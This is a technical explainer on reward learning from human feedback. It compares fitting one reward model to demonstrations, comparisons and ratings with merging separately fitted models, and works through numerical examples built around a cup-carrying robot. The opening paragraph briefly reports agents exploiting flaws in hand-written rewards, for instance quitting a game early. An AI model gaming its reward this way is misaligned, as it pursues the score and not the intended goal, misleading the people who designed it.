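# Pooling evidence versus averaging separately trained models of human preferences

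## Feedback sources, reward models and the ways to combine them

Reward learning is the part of machine learning that tries to work out from human judgements what an artificial system should aim for. It produces a reward model, a fitted function that scores behaviour or text by how much people seem to want it. Further training, usually reinforcement learning, then adjusts the system until its behaviour earns high scores. Engineers use learned rewards because hand-written scoring rules go wrong so often. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a household robot, for which nobody can easily write down a formula for good help. It also lists agents that exploited flaws in their hand-written rewards, for instance by quitting a game early to avoid losing points.

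Suppose such a robot has to carry cups from the living room to the kitchen. To teach it, its owner has steered it through the job three times, picked the better of two recorded runs forty times, and rated twenty other runs from 1 to 10. The robot's designer now has three feedback sources, meaning bodies of human judgements of one type or from one group: demonstrations, comparisons and ratings. Each gives incomplete information about the reward, as Baur, Metz and colleagues point out in *MAVRL* (2026). Demonstrations constrain the reward only along the paths that the owner showed. Comparisons establish which of two runs is better, but they don't settle trade-offs that neither run involved. Ratings put runs in order, but the step from 6 to 7 need not equal the step from 7 to 8. The designer can fit one reward model to all sixty-three judgements, or fit three reward models and merge them afterwards.

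### Fitting a reward model

In the simplest version, the reward of a run is a weighted sum of its features. Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020) taught a real robot arm this way in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*. The designers chose the features in advance, so the robot had to learn only the weights. For the cup robot, the features might be the distance covered on the rug, the tilt of the cup and the time taken. Larger systems use a neural network instead of the weighted sum.

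For comparisons, the usual choice is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that the log-odds of preferring run A to run B equal the difference of their rewards, times a noise parameter β:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β · (r(A) − r(B))))

Suppose a run round the rug has reward 2 and a run across it has reward 1. The owner picks the run round the rug about 73% of the time with β = 1, 95% with β = 3, and 50% with β = 0. Fitting estimates the rewards from the owner's choices. If the owner picked the run round the rug in 8 out of 10 comparisons, the reward difference that makes this record most probable, with β held at 1, is ln(8/2), or about 1.39. Only the difference affects the fit, so rewards of 101.39 and 100 fit exactly as well as 1.39 and 0.

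Ratings and demonstrations need their own fitting methods, which vary between papers. In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) fitted ratings by minimising the squared difference between the predicted and actual rating. They converted each demonstration into a comparison in which it was preferred to a run of random behaviour. Baur and colleagues are more cautious with ratings. They assume that the owner perceives the reward with some noise and reports the band it falls into, and their fitting procedure learns the boundaries between bands.

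In the Bradley–Terry case, such a procedure maximises the likelihood, which is the probability of the observed feedback as a function of the unknown reward. This gives a single best guess of the reward. A Bayesian analysis instead gives a probability distribution over rewards, called the posterior. It multiplies the likelihood by a prior, which is the distribution over rewards before the feedback is taken into account, and rescales the product to sum to one.

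In a toy version, the owner either minds the rug, which makes the run round it better by 2, or does not care, which makes the difference 0. The prior gives each possibility an even chance. The owner then compares the two runs once and picks the one round the rug. With β = 1, an owner who minds does this 88% of the time and an indifferent owner 50% of the time, so the probability that the owner minds rises from 50% to 0.88 / (0.88 + 0.50), or 64%. Two more such choices raise it to 85%.

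### One reward behind many kinds of feedback

A comparison suits this treatment because the options lie in plain view. A demonstration, or a hand on the off switch, looks like a different sort of thing. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, proposed to read all of these as choices. On their account, a person who gives feedback picks one option from a set, often without thinking of it as a choice at all, and tends to pick options with higher reward. The analyst has to supply the set of options and a grounding, which is a rule that translates each option into robot behaviour. The grounding is necessary because a reward function scores behaviour and has nothing to score in a button press or a sentence. The probability of an option is then

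P(c) = exp(β · r(behaviour for c)) / (sum of the same expression over every option in the set)

With two options this is the Bradley–Terry model again. For a demonstration, the options are all the runs the owner could have shown. For the off switch, they are pressing and not pressing. Pressing corresponds to the run so far followed by standing still, and not pressing corresponds to the run the robot was about to complete. The designer can therefore learn from an emergency stop by treating it as a comparison between two runs.

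Jeon and colleagues used a small grid world containing a rug and a goal to see which rewards each kind of feedback rules out. A comparison between two paths that both reached the goal ruled out rewards that favour walking on the rug, but gave no information about the goal's value. A demonstration also ruled out rewards that make the goal bad, because some of the paths not taken never reached it.

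If the pieces of feedback are independent given the reward, their joint probability is the product of their separate probabilities. Each term has its own choice set, grounding and β. The separate β matters because *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) found that overestimating people's consistency can seriously damage the learned reward. In the example of the owner who may or may not mind the rug, suppose three routes lead to the kitchen, one round the rug and two across it, and the owner demonstrates the route round it. An owner who minds does so with probability e² / (e² + 2), about 79%, and an indifferent owner with probability 33%. With even prior odds, combining this demonstration with the earlier comparison (88% against 50%) gives a posterior probability of 81% that the owner minds.

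That small calculation is an example of joint training, which fits one model to the data from all sources, with a separate description of how each source produces its data. The sources can be processed in sequence. Bıyık and colleagues first computed a posterior from the demonstrations and then used it as the prior for the comparisons, which yields the same product as processing both together. The order still mattered because their robot chose which comparisons to ask about. They proved that, under their model of the human, asking after the demonstrations yields at least as much information as asking before them.

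The analyst has to guess the choice set behind a demonstration, and Jeon and colleagues themselves warn that a wrong guess can distort the inferred reward. *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (2025) notes that the set may also be very large or infinite, which makes the sum in the denominator hard to compute directly. The formula also implies that the relative odds of two options don't depend on what other options are available, and Kaufmann and colleagues doubt that people choose so coherently. Reward-rational choice is still in use, and *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) applies it to demonstrations, comparisons and emergency stops. A source that does not fit the formula can still be included in the product if someone specifies a likelihood for it. Baur and colleagues do this for stops, with a model in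 which the chance of an intervention grows as the robot's mistakes accumulate.

### Four levels of combination

Kaufmann and colleagues classify combinations of feedback sources by the role each source plays. For example, demonstrations can initialise a reward model and comparisons can refine it. The level at which the sources are combined matters more than their roles for understanding what gets lost.

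| Level | What the designer takes from each source | How the merging works |
|---|---|---|
| Raw data | Every recorded judgement | Fit one model to all of them |
| Likelihoods or posteriors | A function that grades every possible reward by that source's data | Multiply or average the functions |
| Fitted parameters | The best-fitting weights, perhaps with standard errors | Average the weights |
| Output scores | The score that each finished model gives to a new run | Average the scores |

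The lower three rows are forms of post-hoc combination, in which the designer fits one model per source and merges the results. Given a model of each source, each row determines the one below it, but generally not the one above. The data determine the likelihood, the likelihood determines the best-fitting weights, and the weights determine the scores.

The cup robot shows how averaging separately trained models can go wrong. Suppose the owner gave all three demonstrations with empty cups. Every value of the weight on tilting a full cup then fits the demonstrations equally well. Multiplying the likelihoods causes no problem, because the demonstrations' likelihood is flat in that weight and leaves the estimate from the comparisons unchanged. But a procedure that fits the demonstrations separately may have to return a number anyway, perhaps its starting value of zero. If the comparisons put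 the weight at −2, the plain average is −1, and the merged model penalises tilting a full cup half as much as it should, although there was no evidence against the full penalty. The designer could have seen the problem from the standard errors if the procedure had kept them.

Merging output scores is practical because the models only need to be able to score the same run. Metz and colleagues trained separate reward models on six feedback types in simulated control tasks and averaged their predictions. In one version, they gave less weight to models whose predictions were more uncertain.

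### Joint training versus naive pooling

The literature often conflates two different procedures that operate on the raw data. Joint training keeps a separate description of each source, while naive pooling merges the datasets and fits one model as if all the data came from a single source.

Suppose the owner rated runs in two sittings, in a bad mood at the first and a good mood at the second. Runs round the rug got a 5 at the first sitting and an 8 at the second, while runs across it got a 4 and then a 7. The owner preferred going round the rug by one point both times. But eight of the ten runs round the rug happened to be in the first sitting, and eight of the ten runs across it in the second. Pooling all twenty marks gives an average of 5.6 for runs round the rug and 6.4 for runs across it, so the pooled model sends the robot over the rug. A joint fit with one extra parameter, for how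 much more generous the owner was at the second sitting, recovers the one-point preference from the same marks.

Medical statisticians face this problem in meta-analysis, when they combine patient records from several trials. In a one-stage analysis, they fit a single model to all the records. In a two-stage analysis, they estimate the treatment effect in each trial and then average the estimates. The one-stage models that Burke, Ensor and Riley describe in *Meta‐analysis using individual participant data* (2016) typically include a separate baseline for each trial, which serves the same purpose as the mood parameter above. In *Two-stage or not two-stage?*, Riley, Ensor and colleagues (2023) list ignoring the grouping of patients by trial as one of the mistakes that people can make in a one-stage analysis.

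Riley and colleagues also show that it is easy to wrongly attribute a difference in results to the number of stages. In an analysis of 25 trials of vitamin D against respiratory infections, with 10,933 participants, the one-stage odds ratio was 0.88 and the two-stage odds ratio was 0.80. The results differed because the two analyses used different methods to estimate how much the effect varied between trials. Setting that variation to zero in the two-stage analysis also gave 0.88. When data are scarce, however, the number of stages can itself matter. In seven trials where few patients had the outcome, the two-stage odds ratio was 1.31 and the one-stage odds ratio was 1.91 (both with very wide margins), and Riley and colleagues recommend one stage for such cases. The parallel with reward learning is imperfect, since trials usually measure the same effect in much the same way, while a demonstration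 and a rating bear on the reward through different likelihoods. Still, three demonstrations look more like the scarce case than like the vitamin D trials.

The terminology is inconsistent. Metz and colleagues call their average of six separately trained models "joint-modeling", but Baur and colleagues class the same method as post-hoc combination and contrast it with joint inference. Here, "joint training" means training one shared reward with a likelihood for each source.

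### Three senses of losing information

A combined result loses information when it differs from the posterior that all the data would give. In the toy case, the probability that the owner minds the rug is 70% given the demonstration alone and 64% given the comparison alone. Averaging them gives 67%, while the joint calculation gives 81%, because two independent pieces of evidence that point the same way should reinforce each other. Multiplying the two posteriors would also give 81%, provided the evidence is independent and the prior is counted only once. The joint posterior depends on the assumed likelihoods, so matching it has little value if they are wrong.

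Another sense is that, over many datasets the owner might have produced, one method's estimates may be further from the true reward than another's, given the same data. Suppose that comparisons yield an unbiased estimate of the rug weight with variance 1, and ratings yield an independent unbiased estimate with variance 4. A plain average of the two has variance 1.25, which is worse than using the comparisons alone. Weighting each estimate by the inverse of its variance, the standard second stage in the tutorial by Burke and colleagues, reduces the variance to 0.8.

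Finally, the robot may choose worse actions. A more accurate reward doesn't always lead to better actions, since an error about two routes the robot would never take has no effect, while a tiny error about the best two can reverse the choice. In one grid world, Baur and colleagues measured each learned reward's distance from the true one with a metric that disregards harmless changes such as adding a constant. The mix of feedback types that came closest, at 0.380, produced a policy scoring 82.3, on a scale where 0 is random behaviour and 100 is roughly the best achievable. All four types together were slightly further away, at 0.383, but produced a policy scoring 100. Metz and colleagues found a similar mismatch in simulated locomotion. A humanoid learned to move almost as well as the expert from rewards that correlated poorly with the true one, while a four-legged "ant" did badly with rewards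 that correlated well.

A designer with several feedback sources therefore needs to know when fitting a separate model to each and merging the results loses something in any of these senses. Separate fits may also be safer, because in a joint fit a wrong description of one source can distort the reward that all of them share.

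## When separate fits can be combined without loss

Separate fits can be merged without loss. If the designer of the cup robot fits one posterior to the demonstrations, one to the comparisons and one to the ratings, a formula from probability theory combines the three into the posterior that a joint fit would give. The formula holds only under certain conditions, and most of the ways merging goes wrong involve violating one of them.

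### The exact rule

Write r for the reward, p(r) for the prior and D₁, …, D_M for the data from M sources. If the sources are independent given the reward, the joint posterior is proportional to the prior times one likelihood factor per source:

p(r | D₁, …, D_M) ∝ p(r) · p(D₁ | r) · … · p(D_M | r)

Baur and colleagues start their method from this line. A separate fit to source m yields p(r | D_m) ∝ p(r) · p(D_m | r), so dividing that posterior by the prior gives back the source's likelihood. Doing this for every source puts M copies of the prior in the denominator, and one of them cancels against the prior in front:

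p(r | D₁, …, D_M) ∝ p(r | D₁) · … · p(r | D_M) / p(r)^(M−1)

Dividing by the prior made no difference in the earlier calculation about the owner who may mind the rug, because the prior there gave both possibilities the same chance. Suppose instead that only 20% of owners mind. The demonstration alone raises the probability to 37%, and the comparison alone to 31%. Multiplying those two posteriors and rescaling gives 21%, barely above the prior. Dividing the product by the prior once before rescaling gives 51%, the same as the joint calculation.

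The rule has four requirements. The sources must be independent given the reward. Each fit must pass on its whole likelihood, or a posterior from which the designer can recover that likelihood. The designer must count the prior exactly once. If an unknown parameter other than the reward affects several sources, the fits must not estimate it separately.

### Independence given the reward

Demonstrations and comparisons from the same owner will tend to agree because both depend on the same reward. The condition allows this, but it requires the reward to explain all of the agreement. That is easy to arrange when a program generates the feedback from a known reward, but with people it is an assumption, and often a doubtful one. For example, an owner who was in a hurry all morning may have rushed the demonstrations and also favoured the faster run in every comparison.

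Xu, Zhu and Chen (2013), in *Decentralized Data Reduction with Quantization Constraints*, work through a case with this structure. Two sensors measure a quantity θ, but a constant disturbance Z shifts all their readings equally, and each reading also has its own random noise. Suppose θ has a prior variance of 1 and Z a variance of 0.5, both with mean zero, and both sensors take so many readings that the noise averages out and they settle at 1.5. The correct estimate of θ is then 1.0, with a standard deviation of 0.58. The second sensor adds no information, because it measures the same θ + Z as the first. A designer who treats the sensors as independent and applies the product rule gets 1.2, with a standard deviation of 0.45. With a hundred such sensors, the rule would give 1.49 with a standard deviation of 0.07, while the correct answer would still be 1.0 and 0.58.

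The fault in the hundred-sensor case lies in the merging formula, so the designer can repair it without going back to the raw readings. Xu and colleagues show that the sum of each sensor's readings is still a complete summary if the designer knows about the disturbance. The sensors are independent given θ + Z, so the designer can merge their evidence about θ + Z and then work out what it implies about θ.

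Separate summaries can also lose information when the data are dependent. Suppose each rating equals the run's reward plus the owner's mood that day. One file contains the owner's rating of a standard run, whose reward the designer has fixed at zero. Another contains a rating of a new run from the same day. The standard run's rating depends only on the mood, so a separate fit to that file provides no information about the new run's reward and returns the prior. Merging posteriors over that reward therefore makes no use of the file. But if the standard run is rated 5 and the new run 7, subtracting the first rating from the second shows that the new run's reward is 2. As Xu and colleagues note, summaries that are complete for each source separately need not be complete for the sources together when the data are dependent.

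### What a summary has to keep

A sufficient statistic is a summary of the data that retains everything the data contain about the unknown quantity. Formally, T(x) is sufficient for θ if the likelihood factors as

p(x | θ) = g(T(x) | θ) · h(x)

where h does not involve θ. Two datasets with the same T then lead to the same posterior. If the owner compares the same two runs three times, with β known, the number of times the owner picked the run round the rug is sufficient. The order of the answers makes no difference.

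A less complete summary loses information. In the earlier example, three choices out of three for the run round the rug raised the probability that the owner minds from 50% to 85%. If the source had reported only the majority choice, the probability would have risen only to 66%, because the designer could not have told three out of three from two out of three.

The data processing inequality puts a limit on all such summaries. It uses mutual information, which measures how much an observation reduces uncertainty about something else on average. If someone computes T from the data x without any further access to θ, then

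I(θ; T) ≤ I(θ; x)

with equality exactly when T is sufficient. In the rug example, the count of three choices carries 0.33 bits about whether the owner minds, and the majority verdict carries 0.22. The designer cannot recover the difference by any later processing of the verdict. Another source may happen to supply the same information, but then it comes from that source's data.

When the sources are independent given the reward, a sufficient summary of each source is enough for the joint fit. Xu and colleagues also prove that, under a mild technical condition, summaries that are jointly sufficient must each be sufficient for their own source. A separate fit therefore can't rely on the other sources to make up for details it discards.

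A best-fitting reward usually fails this test. With β = 1, the estimated reward difference is 1.39 whether an owner picks the run round the rug in 8 of 10 comparisons or in 80 of 100. But the standard error is about 0.79 for the smaller set and 0.25 for the larger one, so the two estimates should carry very different weight when combined.

The mean and covariance matrix completely summarize a normal distribution. The covariance matrix contains the variance of every weight and how the errors in each pair of weights move together. For a reward with 1,000 weights, it has 500,500 distinct entries, and for a neural network with a million weights, it would have about 500 billion. Medical statisticians have trouble with much smaller matrices. According to *A new multivariate meta-analysis model for many variates and few studies* (2020), individual studies rarely report an estimate of the full matrix.

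### Counting the prior once

Suppose 100 sources each make one observation of the same unknown number, with a noise variance of 1, and all of them observe 1. Fitted separately with a standard normal prior (mean 0, variance 1), each source gives a posterior with mean 0.5 and variance 0.5. Multiplying the 100 posteriors gives a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.07. The correct posterior, which uses the prior once with all 100 observations, has a mean of 100/101, or 0.99, and a standard deviation of 0.10.

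The multiplied version includes the prior 100 times, which has the same effect as adding 99 invented observations of 0. More sources would not help, because the mean would stay at 0.5 while the standard deviation kept shrinking.

The exact rule corrects this by dividing out the 99 extra copies of the prior. For normal distributions, multiplying adds their precisions (one divided by the variance) and dividing subtracts them. Each posterior has precision 2 and the prior has precision 1, so the merged precision is 100 × 2 − 99 = 101, the correct value. The Bayesian committee machine, described in *Distributed Gaussian Processes* (2015), applies the same division to predictions.

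Another approach is to weaken the prior in advance. *Asymptotically Exact, Embarrassingly Parallel MCMC* (2013) splits a large dataset across M machines and gives each machine the prior raised to the power 1/M, so that the M weakened priors multiply to the original prior. In the example, each source would use a prior with variance 100 and get a posterior mean of 0.99, and the product of the 100 posteriors would be correct with no division.

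Both corrections are mathematically exact, but Vehtari, Gelman and colleagues (2014), in *Expectation propagation as a way of life*, point out a practical weakness in each. Dividing at the end can be numerically unstable. Suppose none of the 100 sources contains information about some other weight. Each fit should then give the prior variance of 1, but sampling error makes each estimate 1.02. The precisions add up to 98.04, and subtracting 99 leaves −0.96, which is not a valid precision.

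The fractional prior may be too weak to keep the separate fits sensible. If an owner picks the same run in all three comparisons, the Bradley–Terry likelihood alone would push the estimated reward difference to infinity. A standard normal prior on the difference keeps the most probable value at 0.88, but a prior with a hundredth of that strength lets it rise to 4.24. Multiplying the exact posteriors would remove this distortion, but that isn't possible when each fit passes on only its best guess or a rough approximation around it.

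Vehtari and colleagues recommend a compromise called expectation propagation, which keeps a simple approximation to each source's likelihood. To update one source, the algorithm combines the original prior with the current approximations for all the other sources, and uses the result as the prior for a new local fit. It then extracts the source's revised contribution from that fit and moves to the next source, cycling until the approximations stop changing. Each local fit uses the full original prior, but the final result counts it only once. The raw data can stay where they are, but the sources have to exchange summaries repeatedly, so the fits are no longer separate in the ordinary sense. The algorithm is also not guaranteed to converge in general.

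### Unknown parameters that sources share

A source usually involves unknowns besides the reward, such as the mood of whoever gave the ratings. If an unknown affects only one source, the separate fit can deal with it locally. Vehtari and colleagues write the contribution of source k to the posterior as

∫ p(D_k | a_k, r) · p(a_k | r) da_k

where a_k is the local unknown. The integral averages over everything a_k might be and leaves a function of r alone. Multiplying these functions gives exactly the same answer as a joint fit that contains every a_k.

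If an unknown affects two sources, it has to remain in both summaries until they have been multiplied together. Suppose the owner rates two runs at one sitting, and each rating is the run's reward plus the owner's mood. The run round the rug gets 3 points above the middle of the scale, and the run across it gets 2. The two rewards have prior variance 1, the mood has prior variance 9, and all three have prior mean 0. If a designer fits each rating separately and averages over the mood each time, nine tenths of each rating is attributed to the mood. The estimated rewards are then 0.3 and 0.2, and their difference is 0.1 with a variance of 1.8, only slightly below the prior variance of 2. In a joint fit, the mood is the same for both ratings, so it cancels and the difference in reward is exactly 1.

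The designer can still fit the files separately if each fit produces a joint distribution over the reward and the mood. Multiplying those distributions, with the mood's prior also counted only once, recovers the difference of 1. Likewise, if several sources share an unknown noise parameter, each of their fits needs to include that parameter in its joint distribution, and the parameter's prior needs to be counted only once.

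Lin and Zeng (2010) proved a closely related result in meta-analysis. *On the relative efficiency of using summary statistics versus individual-level data* compares analyses of original patient records with analyses of each study's summary. For all commonly used parametric and semiparametric models, the records bring no gain in efficiency if the main parameter is the same in every study, the other unknowns differ between studies, and the summaries come from maximum likelihood. Lin and Zeng treat unknowns that the studies have in common as a separate case. The result is asymptotic, which means it describes what happens as the studies become large. It is therefore useful to a designer with thousands of comparisons from each of several sources, but of little use to one with three demonstrations.

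### Two weights and two sources

Merging the means and variances of separate fits can give a result far from the joint answer, even when the designer merges them carefully and counts the prior only once, as a small example shows.

Suppose the cup robot's reward has a weight on speed, with a true value of 3, and a weight on tilting the cup, with a true value of −2. Each weight has a standard normal prior. To keep the algebra short, we treat each source as one direct reading with a noise variance of 0.01. The demonstrations measure the speed weight, with a reading of 3. In every run the owner rated, extra speed came with an equal amount of extra tilt, so the ratings measure only the sum of the weights, with a reading of 1.

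The separate fit to the demonstrations puts the speed weight at 2.97 and leaves the tilt weight at its prior, with mean 0 and variance 1. The separate fit to the ratings puts both weights at 0.50, with a variance of 0.50 each. Here is what the designer gets from different ways of merging them:

| Method | Speed weight | Tilt weight |
|---|---|---|
| True values | 3 | −2 |
| Average the two posterior means | 1.73 | 0.25 |
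| Combine each weight's means and variances, prior counted once | 2.95 | 0.50 |
| Combine with full covariances, prior counted once | 2.95 | −1.93 |
| Joint fit | 2.95 | −1.93 |

Averaging the means gets both weights wrong. Weighting by the variances corrects the speed weight, because the demonstrations determined it far more precisely. But the tilt weight still has the wrong sign, so the robot would count tilting a cup as a small benefit. The merged tilt weight's standard deviation of 0.71 is also too small to reflect this error, since the true value is about 3.5 standard deviations away.

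The full calculation uses precision matrices, which are the inverses of covariance matrices. When someone multiplies normal distributions, their precision matrices add, and the new mean is an average of the old means weighted by those matrices. *Product Kanerva Machines* (2020) uses this rule to combine several memory modules. In the cup example, writing a matrix row by row, the demonstrations have precision (101, 0; 0, 1) and the ratings have precision (101, 100; 100, 101). Adding them and subtracting the prior's (1, 0; 0, 1) gives (201, 100; 100, 101). The weights then have to satisfy

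201 · speed + 100 · tilt = 400

100 · speed + 101 · tilt = 100

and the solution is 2.95 and −1.93. They stop slightly short of 3 and −2 because the prior pulls them a little towards zero.

The 100s off the diagonal make the estimate of the tilt weight depend on the speed weight. They come from the covariance in the ratings' posterior, which is about −0.50, almost as large in magnitude as the variances. If the speed weight is higher than expected, the tilt weight must therefore be lower by nearly the same amount. The ratings alone put both weights at 0.50. The demonstrations raise the speed weight by 2.45, to 2.95, so the tilt weight has to fall by 2.43, to −1.93.

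No merging formula could find the sign without the covariance. A different set of ratings could have measured each weight separately but imprecisely, with a reading of 1 for each and a noise variance of 1.01. Those ratings would give exactly the same posterior means and variances as the actual ones, but for them the merged answer of 2.95 and 0.50 would be correct. A designer who receives only the means and variances cannot tell which set of ratings produced them.

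Neither source could estimate the tilt weight alone, but together they estimate it with a standard deviation of 0.14. The same happens in medicine when studies differ in design or in the outcomes they record. Liu, Liu and Xie (2015), in *Multivariate Meta-Analysis of Heterogeneous Studies Using Only Summary Statistics*, observe that conventional meta-analyses typically exclude any study that cannot estimate the parameter of interest by itself, and that this can waste substantial information. Their method keeps such studies and combines functions derived from each study's summary. They show that, for large samples, it is as efficient as maximum likelihood on all the individual records. In the cup example, that exclusion rule would leave the designer with no sources.

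Joint training can use a simpler summary because it combines the evidence before summarizing it. The reward model of Baur and colleagues outputs a mean and variance for the reward of each action in each situation, but no covariances between rewards. In the cup example, fitting an approximation without covariances to the joint posterior by the usual variational method gives the exact means, 2.95 and −1.93, but understates the variances by about half. Fitting the same approximation to each source and then merging, with the prior counted once, gives means of 1.74 and 0.50. The reported standard deviations, 0.07 and 0.10, are much smaller than those of the merger in the table, and the speed weight is also wrong.

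### Rewards that fit the data equally well

Even a million ratings in the cup example would not have determined the tilt weight. This is an example of partial identifiability, where many different rewards fit a source's data equally well, however much data there is. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) worked out which rewards can be distinguished using different kinds of feedback. They treat a data source as a function f that turns a reward into the data it would produce in unlimited quantity. Two rewards R₁ and R₂ belong to the same group if f(R₁) = f(R₂), in which case no amount of data from that source can distinguish them.

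Demonstrations have a well-known gap of this kind. Ignoring any discount for delay, suppose the reward gains a bonus whenever the robot enters the kitchen and an equal penalty whenever it leaves. The bonus and penalty cancel over any round trip, and this adjustment, called potential shaping, never changes which actions are best. If the demonstrator follows the standard noisy-choice model, demonstrations cannot reveal it. But if the owner can compare any two fragments of behaviour, however short, and chooses according to the Bradley–Terry model with a known β, then unlimited comparisons reveal the reward of every possible step. An owner who never made a mistake would reveal less, because the choices would show only which fragment was better, not by how much.

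One source is less ambiguous than another if it separates every pair of rewards that the other separates, and at least one more. Two sources are incomparable if each separates some pair that the other does not. Skalse and colleagues prove (Theorem 4.1) that combining two incomparable sources leaves strictly less ambiguity than either source alone. Any change to the reward that leaves the combined data unchanged must leave each source's data unchanged, so the combination is at least as informative as either source. Because the sources are incomparable, some change to the reward alters the second source's data but not the first's. That change also alters the combined data, so the combination is strictly more informative than the first source. The same argument holds with the sources swapped.

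In the cup example, changing the tilt weight has no effect on the demonstrations, and raising one weight while lowering the other by the same amount has no effect on the ratings. These ambiguities differ, so the two sources together leave only one possible reward. It is less clear how often real sources complement each other like this. Skalse and colleagues say that most data sources appear to have similar ambiguities within a fixed environment. For instance, unlimited comparisons of fragments already determine everything that noisy-choice demonstrations determine. The researchers suggest that data from several environments may help more. For the cup robot, this could mean showing it both full and empty cups. All of this assumes unlimited data and a correct model of the human. Real datasets leave many more gaps, because nobody compares every fragment.

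The theorem applies to the combined data, and its guarantee may not hold for a merger of two finished reward models. In *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) call the set of rewards that fit a piece of feedback its feasible set. The rewards that fit several pieces of feedback are those in all of their feasible sets, and there are none if the pieces contradict each other. Lazzati and Metelli say that most existing methods pick an arbitrary reward from the feasible set and treat it as the true one.

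The trouble comes from picking one reward for each source before checking which rewards fit both. If we ignore noise, the demonstrations allow any pair of reward weights (3, a), and the ratings allow any pair (b, 1 − b). Only (3, −2) fits both. Suppose the separate fits return (3, 1) and (0, 1). Their average is (1.5, 1), which fits neither source, although each fit agreed perfectly with its own data. This problem remains if the average weights the fits unequally. As long as both fits count for something, their average equals (3, −2) only if both were already (3, −2).

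A more sophisticated merging rule would also fail, because the same two picks could have come from sources that measured other things. If the demonstrations had measured speed minus tilt as 2, they would also have allowed (3, 1), and if the ratings had measured the speed weight as 0, they would also have allowed (0, 1). The overlap would then be (0, −2), where speed has no value. To find the right overlap, the designer needs to know which other rewards are consistent with each source, and a single pick doesn't include that information.

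A designer can average reward functions picked arbitrarily from the feasible sets and still get a correct policy if each source alone is enough to identify the best policies. This works because the total reward a policy earns under an average of two reward functions is the average of what it earns under each, so a policy that is best under both is also best under their average. Skalse and colleagues find that most sources can identify the best policies alone with unlimited data, as long as the robot will work in the environment where it learned. Error-free comparisons are an exception when the outcomes of actions are random. The guarantee no longer holds when some source leaves the best action undetermined, which is also when a designer has the strongest reason to collect a second source.

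Lazzati and Metelli propose keeping the whole feasible set and choosing the option with the smallest worst-case loss. Suppose the designer has only the demonstrations and knows that the tilt weight lies between −5 and 5. The designer can say without error how much better one run is than another that differs only in speed. If the runs differ by one unit of tilt instead, the safest answer is zero, which could be wrong by as much as 5. A conventional fit might also return a tilt weight of zero, but it would not include this error bound. Adding the ratings reduces the feasible set to one point and the worst-case error to zero.

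## Products of experts and Bayesian committee machines

When a reward has too many parameters for a designer to share full posteriors between models, each trained model can still predict the reward of a new run, with a margin of error. The designer then has to merge these predictions, and researchers have proposed at least six formulas for doing so. The formulas look similar, but they treat agreement between models very differently, and some fail badly when there are many models, each trained on little data.

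### Linear and logarithmic pools

Suppose the comparison model predicts that a new run has reward 4, with variance 1, and the demonstration model predicts 1, with variance 4. Both predictions are normal distributions. A linear pool takes their weighted average:

p(r) = w₁ · p₁(r) + w₂ · p₂(r)

A logarithmic pool takes their weighted product and rescales it to sum to one:

p(r) ∝ p₁(r)^w₁ · p₂(r)^w₂

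The weights sum to one in both pools. A plain product gives every distribution an exponent of 1 instead.

| Rule | Mean | Variance | Variance if both models had predicted 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pool, equal weights | 2.5 | 4.75 | 2.5 |
| Logarithmic pool, equal weights | 3.4 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Plain product | 3.4 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The linear pool's mean doesn't depend on how certain each model is, but its variance grows when the models disagree. The other two rules give more weight to the more certain model, but their variance would be the same even if the predictions were 300 points apart, so the designer can't tell from the combined prediction that two models contradict each other.

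The logarithmic pool and the plain product differ in how they treat agreement. If two models both predict 4 with variance 1, the pool returns that same distribution, while the product halves the variance. The pool therefore suits models that repeat the same evidence, and the product suits independent evidence. Cao and Fleet (2015), in *Transductive Log Opinion Pool of Gaussian Process Experts*, justify the pool without any independence assumption. It is the distribution p that minimises

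w₁ · KL(p ‖ p₁) + w₂ · KL(p ‖ p₂)

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one distribution is from another. It is a compromise between the models and does not accumulate their evidence.

### Hinton's experts learn together

The plain product often goes by the name "product of experts", but the original method had a further ingredient. Hinton (2002), in *Training Products of Experts by Minimizing Contrastive Divergence*, modelled data x by multiplying several simple distributions, the experts, and rescaling:

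p(x) = f₁(x) · … · f_M(x) / Z

Here Z is the sum of the numerator over every possible x. The attraction, as Hinton (2000) explains in an earlier technical report with the same title, is that each expert can represent a single constraint, because the other experts give low probability to anything that violates theirs. In a model of good cup-carrying runs, one expert could give high probability to every run with a level cup, even runs that hit a wall, as long as another expert gave collisions low probability.

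An expert trained alone can't be so lopsided, because it has to fit the data by itself. Suppose the data follow a normal distribution with variance 1. Two normal experts fitted separately will each have variance 1, but their product will have variance 0.5, and the product of ten will have variance 0.1. If the two experts are trained together, each can have variance 2, which gives their product the correct variance of 1.

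The difference shows in the formula for adjusting an expert's parameters θ_m. To make the data more probable under the product, training follows the gradient

(average of ∂ log f_m / ∂θ_m over the data) − (average of ∂ log f_m / ∂θ_m over the product's own distribution)

The second average comes from Z and depends on all the experts at once. Fitting an expert alone replaces it with an average over that expert's own distribution, which gives a different answer. The second average is also the difficult part of the calculation. Hinton notes that the derivatives of the rescaling term are hard even to approximate, so he uses a different objective, contrastive divergence, whose derivatives are easier to approximate.

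The justification for Hinton's method therefore does not apply to multiplying separately fitted reward models. Bayes' rule can justify multiplying them if each model learned from different, independent evidence about the same reward.

### Adding rewards multiplies policies

A designer who adds or averages reward scores is also multiplying distributions, though over behaviour and not over rewards. When engineers train a language model on a learned reward, they usually penalise it for moving away from a reference policy, often the model as it was before this training. For a policy π that chooses an output y, the objective is

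(average reward under π) − τ · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where τ sets the strength of the penalty. The policy that maximises it is

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/τ)

Now let π₁, …, π_M be the best policies for M separate rewards. Rearranging the formula gives exp(r_i/τ) ∝ π_i/π_ref, so the best policy for the sum of the rewards is

π_sum ∝ π_ref · (π₁/π_ref) · … · (π_M/π_ref) = π₁ · … · π_M / π_ref^(M−1)

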